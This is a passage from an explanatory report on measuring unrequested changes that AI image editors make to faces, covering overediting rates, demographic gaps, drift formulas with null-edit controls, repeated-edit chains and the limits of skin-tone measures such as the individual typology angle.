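Suppose the score starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.80, 0.72, 0.65 and 0.60. The losses relative to the starting score are 11.1%, 20.0%, 27.8% and 33.3%. The formula gives the average loss over the session, 23.1%, which is smaller than the 33.3% loss in the final picture.

To count overedits, the researchers grouped the 169 attributes into 35 categories, such as red hair, stubble and beanie hat. These describe eight features: hair colour, hair type, hairstyle, moustache, beard, glasses, hat and head position. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled all eight features in every picture. The software then counted the unrequested changes in a table with 35 rows and 35 columns, called the overediting matrix. If the instruction was to make someone's hair red, and the beard label also changed from "clean shaven" to "stubble", the software added one to the cell in the "red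 hair" row and the "stubble" column.

The overediting rate is the number of overedits divided by the number of instructions. A session with two overedits in four instructions has a rate of 0.5, or 50 per 100 instructions. The rate can exceed 1 because one edit can cause several overedits.

The table below gives the averages for each editor, with CelebA first and CelebSET second. The judge's score is the lower of its ratings for edit success and preservation.

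| Editor | Loss of facial similarity | Overedits per 100 instructions | Judge's score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 29.9% / 22.3% | 13.8 / 19.3 | 79.6 / 77.4 |
| SeedEdit 3.0 | not tested / 28.2% | not tested / 17.8 | not tested / 77.0 |
| Bagel-Edit | 30.3% / 30.8% | 15.7 / 20.6 | 76.2 / 75.1 |
| Flux-Kontext-Pro | 28.7% / 26.2% | 17.8 / 20.9 | 68.4 / 66.1 |
| Qwen-Edit | 32.7% / 44.8% | 21.6 / 27.9 | 72.9 / 74.0 |
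| Flux-Dev | 89.4% / 83.7% | 64.0 / 68.4 | 31.4 / 28.7 |

Nair and colleagues report an average of about 25 overedits per 100 instructions. The average falls to about 20 without Flux-Dev, one of the six editors, which its developers optimised for generating images and which often produced cartoonish edits. Several of these products now have newer versions, so the figures describe an earlier generation of editors.

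The most common overedits involved hair. Requests for a bob cut often produced straight or brown hair as well, and requests for mutton chops (long, thick sideburns) often added a handlebar moustache. The researchers suggest that the editors learned these combinations because they often appear together in training pictures. Facial similarity usually fell most when the instruction was to turn the head. Bagel-Edit lost 18.8% on hair edits to CelebA photos and 53.0% on head-position edits. Some of this loss may come from the new angle itself.

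### Differences between groups

In the CelebSET photos, dark-skinned men had the highest rate of overedits in 23 of the 24 combinations of editor and instruction type. For hair edits, Nano Banana made 32.1 overedits per 100 instructions on dark-skinned men and 15.3 on dark-skinned women, the next highest group. SeedEdit 3.0 made 33.3 on dark-skinned men and 17.0 on light-skinned men, its next highest group. The exception was Nano Banana's accessory edits, where the rate was 50.3 for dark-skinned women and 32.9 for dark-skinned men.

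Older faces had higher rates in all 20 combinations in CelebA and in 21 of 24 in CelebSET. In hair edits on CelebA photos, Nano Banana made 20.0 overedits per 100 instructions on older people and 13.4 on younger people. But CelebSET's older group had only 41 photos of eight people, so one person with an unusual hairstyle could noticeably affect the average. CelebA's older group is more reliable because it had 136 photos of 116 people. The group of dark-skinned men was also small, with 95 photos of 16 men.

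Apart from Qwen-Edit and Flux-Dev, the editors showed no consistent gap by gender or skin tone in facial similarity or in the judge's scores. A report using only those two measures would have missed most of the difference visible in the counts.

### How reliable the overedit counts are

The matrix depends on Gemini's labels, so Nair and colleagues compared them with the majority view of four people on 300 images that SeedEdit 3.0 made from 12 photographs. Gemini matched the majority on 79.65% of the labels, slightly more than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-4o matched it on 70.3%.

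With eight labels per picture, this means about 1.6 disagreements per picture. If the errors were random, comparing Gemini's labels would produce more than one false change per edit on average. The measured rates are much lower, so most of the errors must be the same before and after an edit and cancel out. For example, people gave no hair type in 96 cases, often because the hair was very short or only slightly wavy, and Gemini labeled nearly all of them straight or curly. If the label is the same before and after an edit, it doesn't count as an overedit. But even a few inconsistent labels can matter. A typical instruction leaves seven features out, so a false change in only 1% of those comparisons would add 7 overedits per 100 instructions, a large share of the average of 20.

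The labels could also inflate the counts for men. Ten of the 35 categories describe beards and moustaches, so a man whose stubble becomes a goatee adds to the count, while most women have no facial hair to alter. Very short hair, which is more common among men, is also harder to label consistently. Neither problem directly explains why dark-skinned men had higher rates than light-skinned men, but both could contribute if the two groups of celebrities wore different beards or haircuts. The check of Gemini's labels used only three photos from each group, too few to show whether Gemini mislabels dark-skinned men more often. Recalculating the rates without the facial hair categories would be a simple way to test their effect.

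Some changes recorded as overedits may have been necessary for the requested edit. The list of common patterns includes cases where another label became "none" after a request for curly hair, so the matrix counts features that disappear. It could also count a haircut hidden by a new beanie.

The drop in facial similarity after the first edit may be partly due to how the researchers selected the starting photos. Each one closely matched another photo of the same celebrity, with a score above 0.95 in CelebA or above 0.85 in CelebSET, so almost any new picture of the person would match less closely. The software also keeps the best match from several reference photos, so an edit that makes someone look ten years younger could score well if it resembles an old photo of them.

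The matrix has no categories for skin tone, age or attractiveness, which is its most important limitation for studying drift. An editor could lighten the skin and remove the wrinkles in every photo and still have an overediting rate of zero. The study is good evidence that editors often change features nobody mentioned, and weaker evidence that they do so more often for dark-skinned men and older people. It doesn't show that the changes made anyone lighter, younger or more attractive.

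### Edit success and preservation

An editor that returns the original photograph unchanged gets a perfect score on every preservation measure. *ComplexBench-Edit* (2025) raises this objection to pixel differences calculated over the whole image, and instead measures only the regions that should stay the same. An unchanged photograph still scores perfectly on those regions, so the solution is to report preservation alongside edit success.

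Qian and colleagues measured whether an edit succeeded by asking GPT-4o a multiple-choice question about each edited picture, such as what colour the mug is now. When they gave GPT-4o the original photos, it answered only 17% of the questions correctly. An editor that did nothing would therefore score about 17% for success and get a perfect score for preservation. The table shows results for some of the editors they tested.

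| Editor | Edits carried out | SSIM outside the edited object | CLIP similarity outside the edited object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 85.0% | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| OmniGen | 60.7% | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| MagicBrush | 48.3% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| OneDiffusion | 29.8% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| HQ-Edit | 7.7% | 0.48 | 0.89 |

OneDiffusion preserved the most but carried out fewer than a third of the edits. GPT-Image-1, released by OpenAI in 2025, carried out the most but had a low SSIM. Its high CLIP score suggests that it kept the general content while redrawing the details. A user who wants a new background for a product photo might accept that, but redrawing the details can change a person's likeness.

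Newer editors can still score well on identity by changing very little. When Ilyosbekov asked five editors for a facelift preview, FLUX 3's outputs had the highest median facial similarity, at 0.96. The colour difference in the jaw and neck was only 0.9, compared with 3.8 to 6.8 for the others, because FLUX 3 had mostly returned the photo unchanged. Ranking the editors by identity alone would have put it first even though it had barely made the requested edit. Choosing an editor by edit success alone can instead favour one that loses the person's identity. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026), a study of edited retinal scans, found that settings chosen for realism and edit success could produce what looked like a different person's eye.

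An editor can do badly at both following the instruction and preserving the rest of the image, as HQ-Edit did, or it can improve at both. *SR-Edit* (2026) added a correction step to Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit that raised SSIM outside the edited region from 0.87 to 0.94 and slightly improved the match between the picture and the instruction. *ACEdit* (2026) tested chains of ten edits and raised the judge's preservation score from 3.03 to 3.85 out of 5. It scored instruction following separately to check that an editor hadn't achieved stability by skipping edits. These results make it harder to defend unrequested changes to a face as an unavoidable side effect of a capable editor.

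### Why a small distance can hide a large change

Most distance measures give every part of a picture the same weight, but people pay far more attention to faces than to walls. In a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a face that fills a square of 128 by 128 takes up about 1.6% of the area. If an editor lightens every pixel of the face by 20 steps out of 255 and changes nothing else, the mean squared error over the whole picture is 0.0156 × 20² = 6.25. This corresponds to a PSNR of 40.2 decibels, where a higher PSNR means a smaller change. The Qwen autoencoder scores 33.4 decibels when it compresses and reconstructs ordinary photographs without any edit. By this measure, visibly lightening someone's skin is a smaller change than reconstruction errors that most viewers would never notice.

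Measures based on area have the same problem. If DICE marked this entire face as an unwanted change, the face would add only 1.6% to the total, less than an altered patch of sky would. The irises that turned blue in Rona Wang's headshot were even smaller, yet eye colour is one of the features people list when they describe someone.

Measuring the face separately helps, and measuring individual features such as the skin, eyes and jaw helps more. But even a precise distance doesn't indicate the direction of a change. Making a face 20 steps lighter gives the same squared error as making it 20 steps darker, so an editor that always lightens skin would get the same score as one that lightens half the faces and darkens the rest by the same amount.

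## Telling drift in one direction from random error

To find out which way an image editor drifts, an evaluator has to keep the sign of each change. The evaluator scores an attribute, such as skin lightness or apparent age (the age a viewer or a program would guess from a face), in both images and subtracts the source image's score from the edited image's score. Over many photographs, random increases and decreases cancel out, while drift in one direction leaves a nonzero average change.

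### The formula for drift

Part of that average may have nothing to do with the instruction. The editor redraws the whole picture every time, and scoring software can react to redrawn skin even where a person would see no difference. A null edit measures this part: the evaluator gives the same editor the same photograph and asks for it back unchanged. With n photographs and an attribute score s, drift is:

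drift = (1/n) Σ [s(edited) − s(source)] − (1/n) Σ [s(null edit) − s(source)]

Suppose an editor adds hats to 400 portraits and lightens the skin by an average of 3.0 points on CIELAB's 100-point lightness scale. Null edits of the same portraits lighten it by an average of 1.2 points. The drift from adding the hats is therefore 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8 points.

The evaluator should publish all three numbers, because the subtraction can hide a large change. An editor that lightened every face by 3.0 points, even when asked to do nothing, would have a drift of zero by this formula. In that case, the average change in the null edits would be the evidence of a lean.

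To compare two groups, the evaluator calculates the drift in each and subtracts:

gap = drift in group A − drift in group B

If half of the 400 portraits show dark-skinned people and drift by 2.9 points, and the other half show light-skinned people and drift by 0.7, the overall figure of 1.8 hides a gap of 2.2 points. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) reports such a difference between groups, with editors lightening portraits of Black and Indian people more often than portraits of White people.

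### Controls and sample size

Researchers already use null edits, which tell an editor to preserve the picture, for other purposes. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests whether AI models explain their answers honestly. The researchers used an editor to remove one object from a photograph and measured how far a model's answers shifted. They also ran a null edit to check that redrawing alone didn't cause the shift. Removing the object shifted the answers more than the null edit did.

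Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, define an editor's bias as its failure to return the same picture when asked to change nothing. Like Libman and colleagues, they separate the editing network's errors from the autoencoder's. With an open model, an evaluator can run the autoencoder alone to measure how much of the change in a picture that should have stayed the same comes from compression.

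However, null edits are an imperfect control. Wang and colleagues observed that pictures degraded faster under repeated null edits, and they suggest including such instructions in training. If a request to change nothing is unusual for an editor, its null edits may alter a face more than ordinary edits do, and subtracting them would make the drift look too small. The evaluator could check for this with a second control, by requesting a change far from the person, such as a different colour for a parked car, and scoring the face again.

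The number of photographs needed depends on how much the changes vary. If changes in apparent age have a standard deviation of 5 years, the 95% margin of error on the average for n photographs is 1.96 × 5/√n. The margin is about 1 year with 100 photographs and half a year with 400. The difference between the averages of two groups of 400 has a margin of about 0.7 years, because both averages are uncertain.

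This calculation assumes that each photograph shows a different person. In the CelebSET test by Nair and colleagues, each editor produced about 13,300 pictures of dark-skinned men, but these show only 16 people, so the results are far from independent. An evaluator can allow for this by resampling people rather than pictures. A computer draws people from the sample at random, with repeats, calculates the drift, and does this thousands of times to see how much the result varies.

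The sample should also cover the full range of the attribute, and the instructions should be narrow, such as adding a hat. Each instruction needs several runs because the random starting noise affects the result. The pictures also need aligning because the model may crop them. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Nano Banana Pro for exact replicas and found that it almost always cropped the picture on the first attempt.

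The scoring software also needs testing. Tang and colleagues gave visibly deteriorated copies of pictures to 23 programs that rate a picture's quality without comparing it to the original. Only two consistently gave the worse pictures worse scores. BRISQUE, a popular measure on which lower scores are better, gave a clean picture 34.1 and its noisy twentieth copy −9.8. These programs don't rate faces, but software that scores age or attractiveness could make similar mistakes on redrawn skin. People who don't know which picture is the source should therefore rate at least a sample of the pairs.

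### A push toward youth or a pull toward a typical age

Even a carefully measured average can give the wrong idea of what an editor is doing. Suppose an editor changes four people's apparent ages as shown below, while null edits don't change them. The last two columns show the predictions of two simple explanations.

| Age in source | Age after edit | Change | Uniform push | Pull toward 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
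| 25 | 27 | +2 | −3.25 | +1.7 |
| 40 | 38 | −2 | −3.25 | −1.6 |
| 55 | 50 | −5 | −3.25 | −4.9 |
| 70 | 62 | −8 | −3.25 | −8.2 |

The mean change is −3.25 years, so a headline could fairly report that the editor makes people look younger. But the youngest person looks older after the edit, and the oldest loses the most years. Fitting a straight line to the changes gives:

change = 7.2 − 0.22 × source age

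The slope of −0.22 means that the change falls by 0.22 years for every extra year of source age. The line crosses zero at 7.2/0.22, or about 33. In other words, the editor moves each person about 22% of the way toward an apparent age of 33. A uniform push of −3.25 years leaves a total squared error of 54.75, while the line leaves 0.30. (A line fits more easily because it has two adjustable numbers instead of one, and a real audit would need far more than four people.)

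If this editor pulls apparent age toward a middle value, the average change depends on who is in the sample. An evaluator who tested it on people in their twenties would find that it makes people look older, while one who tested it on people in their fifties would find that it makes them look about five years younger. Both would be right about their samples, so an audit should report the mean change along with the slope of the change against starting age and the age at which the change crosses zero.

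This editor's pull toward age 33 would still make most adults look younger in a country where most are over 33. Comparing that crossing point with the average age of the faces in the training data helps identify the cause. If that average is also 33, copying what is typical explains the result. If it is 38, the line predicts a change of −1.2 years at that age, which a pull toward the typical face can't explain. There would have to be another cause, such as a reward model that scores younger faces higher.

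Measurement error can also produce a negative slope. If the software guesses too high for one source image by chance, its guess for the edited image will probably be lower, even if the face is the same. When the errors in the two pictures are independent, they create a slope of:

−(variance of the error) / (variance of the source scores)

The source ages above have a standard deviation of about 17 years. An independent error of 5 years would give a slope of −25/289, or about −0.09, which is less than half the −0.22 slope. Errors that recur in both pictures cancel out, as when someone always looks older than they are. The simplest remedy is to fit the line against people's real ages instead of the software's guesses for the source images. The evaluator can also check whether the null edits show the same slope.

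### How an editor fills in lost detail

Edited faces can drift toward the typical face without any preference for it, because the editor has to replace details it has lost. Suppose 20 out of 100 people have faint freckles that the encoder loses, so that a face with freckles and one without give the same latent. If the network always draws the most likely face, none of the 100 edited faces will have freckles.

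The network could instead draw freckles on one face in five, at random. The overall share would stay at 20%, but only 4 of the 20 freckled people would keep their freckles, and 16 of the 80 others would gain some. The drift in freckles would be zero, although 32 people would be drawn incorrectly. With this kind of error, a feature with share p disappears from a fraction 1 − p of the people who had it, so rarer features are more likely to be lost.

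An evaluator can detect this by splitting the sample by whether the person has freckles in the source image. The share with freckles falls by 80 percentage points among people who had them and rises by 20 among people who didn't. The overall share stays steady only if freckles are as common in the training data as among users. If only 5% of the training faces had freckles, random drawing would cut the share among users from 20% to 5%.

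The best-known example of filled-in detail comes from *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), an older method for sharpening photographs. PULSE took a tiny, blurred face and searched a face generator's output for a sharp one that would shrink to the same blurred picture. Many different faces can shrink to the same picture, so the result was a plausible person but not necessarily the right one. When given a low-resolution photograph of Barack Obama, PULSE produced a white man.

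Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues showed in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) that unbalanced training data is only part of the cause. They applied PULSE to blurred images of animals, using a generator trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats. It turned 80% of the cats into dogs but only 2% of the dogs into cats, so the method exaggerated the imbalance in its data. When cats were the majority in the training data, 98% of the dogs became cats.

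The reason is a short piece of probability. Suppose a blurred picture looks like a cat, but the blur is so strong that a cat is at most twice as likely as a dog to produce it. Since dogs are four times as common, the probability that the animal is a dog is at least:

0.8 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

A program that aims for the highest accuracy will therefore produce a dog every time. Jalal and colleagues recommend posterior sampling, which picks at random from the possible originals in proportion to their probability. This method turns about as many cats into dogs as dogs into cats, and a user who gets the wrong result can run it again.

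Posterior sampling keeps each group's share steady but leaves the smaller group with a higher error rate. Steady shares and equal error rates conflict whenever one group is a majority and the software can't always tell the groups apart. In the freckles example, an equal error rate of 10% would remove freckles from 2 of the 20 people who have them and add them to 8 of the 80 who don't, so the total would rise from 20 to 26. Jalal and colleagues also proved that equal error rates depend on how people are grouped. If the pictures can't fully separate South Asian from East Asian faces, no method can have equal rates for White and Asian people and also for White, South Asian and East Asian people. Auditors who compare groups therefore have to explain why they chose those groups.

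Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues later found similar errors in other sharpening methods in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024). They trained models on faces with the same racial mix as common large datasets, and the models failed to reconstruct people from minority groups.

Current editors work from much more of the original image than the blurred picture in the Obama example, which kept one pixel in 1,024. Alibaba's Qwen autoencoder keeps about one value in twelve. Lost detail is therefore a good explanation for missing freckles, pores and faint scars, especially when the face is small, but a poor explanation for a large change in skin colour. Missing information is also a good explanation when an edit reveals something new, such as the far side of a turned head.

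A picture loses far more detail when it is turned into words and then back into a picture. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) describes loops in which one model writes a description of a picture and another generates a new picture from that description. The outputs showed more young people than the original photographs did for every activity and emotion tested, and more female-presenting people for every emotion. The generator had to supply whatever the description left out. These results are evidence about text-to-image generation rather than editing, because an editor receives the photograph itself.

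### When smoothing looks like beautification

A face that becomes more typical may also become more attractive to viewers. In *Attractive Faces Are Only Average* (1990), Judith Langlois and Lori Roggman blended photographs of students by averaging their pixel values. Raters found blends of 16 or 32 faces more attractive than the individual faces were on average. An editing model that only moved faces toward the average could therefore raise their attractiveness scores, even if nobody had trained it to make people more attractive.

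Thomas Alley and Michael Cunningham disputed how far the finding goes, replying in 1991 that averaged faces are attractive but that very attractive faces are not average. In 1994 David Perrett, Keith May and Sakiko Yoshikawa found that people preferred a blend of the most attractive women's faces to a blend of all the women's faces. Blending also removes spots and wrinkles, because they rarely fall in the same place on two people, so part of a blended face's appeal may come from smoother skin rather than a more typical shape.

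Image software can produce the same smoothing. Menon and colleagues show that the best output for a program trained to minimise squared pixel error is the average of all the sharp pictures that fit its input. Suppose plain skin has a brightness of 150, a freckle has a brightness of 120, and each point on a cheek has a 20% chance of being part of a freckle. The average is 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 120 = 144 at every point. The cheek becomes perfectly even, but its overall brightness matches that of an average freckled cheek. In an audit, measured skin tone would not change, but measured attractiveness might rise a lot.

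Many current editors use flow matching, which also usually trains on squared error. At the first step, when the new picture is still pure noise, the network's best prediction points toward the average of all the plausible results. Later steps narrow this to one result. If they leave too much of the fine detail unresolved, skin will stay close to that smooth average.

An evaluator can separate smoothing from other changes by adding another control. They use ordinary software, with no face-specific processing, to blur the source image until the skin has as little fine texture as in the edited image. Suppose raters give the source 3.8 out of 7, the blurred copy 4.2 and the edited image 4.5. Smoothing then accounts for 0.4 of the 0.7-point gain, and the remaining 0.3 must come from something else, such as the face's shape, colour or expression.

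The remainder could still be a pull toward typical features. Mischa Anouk Smith's higher cheekbones and beaming smile in the dalmatian picture can't come from blur, but people often smile in photographs, so a smile might be typical. People who already get high attractiveness ratings offer a better test, because their ratings should fall if the editor pulls faces toward the average, but hold steady or rise if it beautifies everyone. As with age, the evaluator first needs to rule out measurement error, for example by selecting the people with one set of ratings and measuring the change with another.

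### Colour casts over the whole picture

Skin can also change colour because the colours of the whole picture shift. Developers described this problem on Google's AI forum in 2026. One was using Nano Banana Pro and its successor, Nano Banana 2, to show clothes on models, with strict instructions to preserve the face, skin tone, lighting and background. In the post *Consistent color shift/oversaturation in image-to-image with NanoBanana (NB Pro & NB2)*, this developer reported that the colours became more saturated, the skin turned reddish and blotchy, and the background shifted slightly too.

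Another post, *Edited images return with a slight pink color cast*, describes a pink tint from the same two models after Google replaced a preview version. The tint was visible at the two higher resolutions but barely at the lowest, and it grew each time the developer re-edited a picture. These are user reports without measurements, and they can't show how common the problem is. If the details are right, the tint is more likely to be a processing fault than a learned preference about skin, because it depends on resolution and affects product photographs.

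An evaluator can separate a colour cast from a change in the skin by measuring a neutral object in the same light, like the white shirt in the earlier lighting example. If a cheek moves 5 points toward red on CIELAB's green–red scale and a grey wall beside it moves 4, only about 1 point is specific to the skin. This is approximate, because a cast doesn't shift every colour by the same amount. The wall's change still belongs in the audit as an unrequested change, and the skin still looks redder in the finished picture, but that redness is weak evidence that the editor treats skin or faces differently.

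Wang and colleagues ran ten null edits in a row on 120 photographs and illustrations of creatures, buildings and scenery, using four editors. To find which part of an editor causes shifts of this kind, they tested the generating network and the autoencoder separately in two open models. The network caused most of the gradual change in broad features such as colour and tone, while the autoencoder added a steadier error at all scales. Passing the picture through the autoencoder sometimes kept its colours more stable.

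Their correction supports this explanation. After each round, it adjusts only the broad part of the latent, keeping that part's average and spread close to those of earlier rounds. For FLUX.2, an editor from Black Forest Labs, the structural similarity (SSIM) between photographs of creatures and their tenth copies rose from 0.81 to 0.93 in the corrected version. That version also skipped the repeated decoding and encoding, but the correction still helped in a separate test where both versions skipped those steps.

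### Repeated edits

Editing a picture again and again makes small errors easier to see. It can also separate a push from a pull. If each edit moves a score x a fraction k of the way toward a typical value m, then after n edits:

xₙ = m + (1 − k)ⁿ (x₀ − m)

With the figures from the age example, k = 0.22 and m = 33, a 70-year-old would look about 44 after five edits and 36 after ten. A 25-year-old would look about 31 after five. Different starting faces end up near the same age. If each edit instead took 3.25 years off everyone's apparent age, the two people would stay 45 years apart, at least until the younger one's apparent age reached zero.

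*A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) gives a more general version of this argument. It treats a loop as a Markov chain, a process in which each picture depends only on the one before it and on chance. If the chain can move between any of its possible states and doesn't get stuck in a cycle, its results settle into one fixed distribution, whatever the first picture was. In experiments with handwritten digits and a small set of photographs, the change from one round to the next shrank quickly. The distance from the start grew, then levelled off in two of the three kinds of loop tested.

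Editors sometimes show a similar pattern. *Agent Banana* reports that, for several editors, changes to areas that nobody asked to edit became smaller with each successive edit, even though the pictures kept getting less faithful to the original. The paper's explanation, which remains a hypothesis, is that repeated redrawing moves these areas toward the textures and styles that the generator usually produces. An evaluator therefore has to compare every picture with the source, not only with the previous picture.

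Tang and colleagues created *Banana100*, a set of 28,000 pictures, by running much longer chains of 100 edits. They started from 13 AI-generated images and mostly asked Nano Banana Pro for an exact replica "with no alterations". Damage was obvious after about five to ten steps, and by step 20 some pictures had a green tint. In a grid of cartoon faces, the eyes were red, orange, purple and blue. The editor began reducing these to red and blue at the second step, and every colour gradient in the eyes vanished within five steps. This resembles the loss of rare features in the freckles example, but the editor's summary of its reasoning mentioned only red and blue, so it may not have detected the other colours from the start.

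Other editors deteriorated in different ways. Nano Banana 2 added wrinkle-like lines along the edges of objects, FLUX.2 added scattered dots, and Qwen Image Edit simplified textures. On a face, wrinkle-like lines might make someone look older, and simplified textures might make them look younger. Tang and colleagues left out realistic human faces because distorted ones are disturbing to look at, so their test can't show whether this happens. Newer editors still deteriorate. *MTEdit*, published in October 2026, found growing visual faults over eight edits in most of the editors it tested, including commercial ones.

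### Five rounds of cultural edits

In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues used repeated edits to study cultural bias. They generated pictures of people, food, buildings and other subjects from China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. In the Multi-Loop Edit part of the study, five AI editors were then instructed five times in a row to "Change the image to represent" a given subject and era in a given country. According to the extended version of the paper (2025), 17 experts rated the starting picture and the results of rounds one, three and five. Each expert rated only pictures for their own country, scoring image quality and cultural accuracy from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

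The table shows how far the experts' scores fell between the starting picture and the fifth round, for three of the editors.

| Country | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 Kontext | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | −2.4% | −58.4% | −64.0% |
| India | +0.9% | −28.1% | −19.1% |
| Kenya | −1.2% | −6.4% | −19.9% |
| Korea | +2.3% | −64.6% | −61.1% |
| Nigeria | −10.4% | −62.6% | −66.1% |
| United States | −7.9% | −68.7% | −62.2% |

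CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches its description, rose by 0.7% on average over the same five rounds, so an evaluator who relied on it would have missed the decline. The changes also got smaller from round to round, as in the other loops, so a picture could stabilize while the experts still rated it badly. Ratings held up best for Stable Diffusion 3.5, but it also changed the pictures least.

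Much of the fall in ratings is more likely to come from general deterioration than from a simple drift toward an American look. When Seo and colleagues generated pictures without naming a country, the results closely resembled those for the United States. If the editors had made every picture look more American, ratings for the American pictures should have fallen least, but they fell about as much as those for the Nigerian ones. Differences between countries are also hard to interpret, because different people rated each country's pictures and some may have been stricter.

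The study also can't measure drift as defined above. Every round asked for a change and there were no null edits for comparison, so requested and unrequested changes are mixed together. The starting pictures were AI-generated, and the experts did not score skin tone, apparent age or attractiveness. The results show that repeated editing can damage a picture in ways that standard scores miss, which is a reason to keep human raters in any audit of faces.

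### The "exact replica" chains of 2025

In some of the most widely seen examples of repeated editing, the subject's skin became darker. Know Your Meme's *Replicate This Image 100 Times* (2025) traces the trend to 27 March 2025, when an X user posted the results of asking ChatGPT 74 times to "create the exact replica of this image, don't change a thing". The original photograph showed the user's pale, curly-haired friend, and the final image showed a heavier woman with dark skin.

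Others reported similar results. In April another user repeatedly asked for the "distracted boyfriend" meme as it would look five seconds later, and the white people in it became shorter and browner. The Daily Dot's *People are feeding AI the same image 100 times* reports claims that chains usually changed people from white to Black or Asian, and quotes a user who said that xAI's Grok 3 turned a white man into an Asian man when asked for a replica. However, TechRadar's *ChatGPT viral trend gone wrong* describes a chain of 101 copies that began with a picture of the actor Dwayne Johnson and ended as abstract art.

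A colour cast could explain much of the darkening. DailyAI's *Create a replica of this image. Don’t change anything* (2025) mentions an orange tint in the chains, which some users attributed to a preference for warm tones in photography. If each copy lost just 1% of its brightness, too little to notice in a single edit, the 74th would have less than half the original brightness (0.99⁷⁴ ≈ 0.48). Once the skin looked brown, the editor might also have redrawn the hair and features to match. Nobody has tested this explanation on the viral chains, and it doesn't rule out learned associations between skin colour, weight and facial features.

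The chains are weak evidence about how editors treat people in general, because users had reason to post the strangest results and most of the examples began with white people. The chains are also weak evidence about a single edit, because after a few dozen rounds the editor is working on a damaged picture unlike anything a user would upload. Still, they count against the idea that every editor lightens skin whenever it redraws a face.

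A controlled version would start from faces with many skin tones, run several chains of edits from each, and measure a grey card in every picture. If the skin and the card darkened together, the cause would be a cast over the whole picture. If dark faces became lighter and light faces darker while the card stayed grey, the editor would be moving all faces toward a typical skin tone. The chains would show a push toward lighter or darker skin only if faces of every tone shifted in the same direction while the card stayed the same.

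## Lighter skin

Many of the "exact replica" chains ended with darker skin, but in the most detailed study of single edits, most of the 5,040 edited portraits showed lighter skin than the source image. The editor may have drawn skin with less pigment, or put the same skin in brighter light. An editor can also change features such as the nose and hair so that viewers see a person of another race, even if the skin colour stays the same. An audit should measure these changes separately, because brighter light on a face alters a person much less than different skin or a different apparent race.

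### Pigment and light in a photograph

The brightness of skin in a photograph depends on the light and on the share of it that the skin reflects. Skin with more pigment reflects less. A cheek that measures 20 could be reflecting 20% of a light of 100, or 40% of a light of 50. Feng, Bolkart and colleagues point out in *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation* (2022) that it's impossible to tell which from the pixel alone.

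Software that estimates skin colour from a photograph has to make assumptions about what skin and lighting usually look like. Feng and colleagues tested programs that build 3D faces from photographs and found that most made dark skin much too light. The most widely used statistical model of facial colour came from 200 White people, so programs that relied on it tended to reconstruct a dark face as a light face in dim light. The researchers reduced the error by estimating the lighting from the whole scene instead of a cropped face, and by building a new colour model from people with a balanced range of skin tones.

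An image editor could make the same mistake when it moves someone to a new setting. To draw a dark-skinned person in a bright office, it has to estimate how much of the darkness in the source image comes from the skin rather than the lighting. If it attributes too much to the lighting, it will lighten the person's skin. Feng and colleagues did not test editors, so this is only a possible explanation.

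### The individual typology angle

The most common way to express skin colour as one number is the individual typology angle (ITA). It uses two of the three CIELAB values, lightness (L\*) and the position on the blue–yellow scale (b\*):

ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π

The result is in degrees, and a higher angle means lighter skin. Researchers usually divide the angles into six categories.

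| ITA | Category |
|---|---|
| Above 55° | Very light |
| 41° to 55° | Light |
| 28° to 41° | Intermediate |
| 10° to 28° | Tan |
| −30° to 10° | Brown |
| Below −30° | Dark |

Suppose a cheek has an L\* of 45 and a b\* of 18. Its angle is arctan(−5/18) × 180/π = −15.5°, which is brown. The light on it then doubles while the camera's exposure stays the same. CIELAB's formulas use cube roots, so doubling the light multiplies both L\* + 16 and b\* by the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. L\* rises to 61 × 1.26 − 16 = 60.9 and b\* rises to 22.7. The new angle is 25.6°, which is tan, although the skin's pigment has not changed.

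Doubling the light raises the ITA of light skin less than that of brown skin. A cheek with an L\* of 68 and a b\* of 16 goes from 48.4° to 63.2°, a gain of 15 degrees, compared with 41 for the brown cheek. An editor that brightened every portrait equally would seem to lighten brown skin almost three times as much as light skin. An evaluator who compares groups by ITA has to correct for the lighting first, for example with a neutral object in the same light.

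The errors can be large in real photographs. In *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions*, Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2026) calculated the angle for 920 patches of healthy skin that dermatologists had sorted into six types. The ITA category matched the dermatologists' type for only 22.9% of the patches, while always guessing the most common type would have been right for 51.3%. One patch of the second-darkest type, photographed in bright light or with a flash, had an angle of 59°, which put it in the lightest category. A patch of the lightest type in shadow had an angle of −7°. The researchers conclude that the angle is least stable for dark skin, although they had only 15 patches of the two darkest types.

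Errors can also differ between groups when every picture goes through the same process. In *True to Tone?*, Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026) applied skin colours from 827 photographs to a digital human and produced 19,848 images under different lighting. Colour errors were consistently larger for darker skin. If an audit of AI image editors finds a gap between groups, part of that gap could therefore come from how software handles colour.

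Even instruments that touch the skin can give different readings. *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* (Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues, 2026) measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices, and the angles differed by an average of 36 degrees. One device placed a person who reported having very light skin in the darkest category. But each device was consistent when it measured the same person twice. An audit can tolerate a constant error because it cancels out when the same software measures the source image and the edit.

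### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

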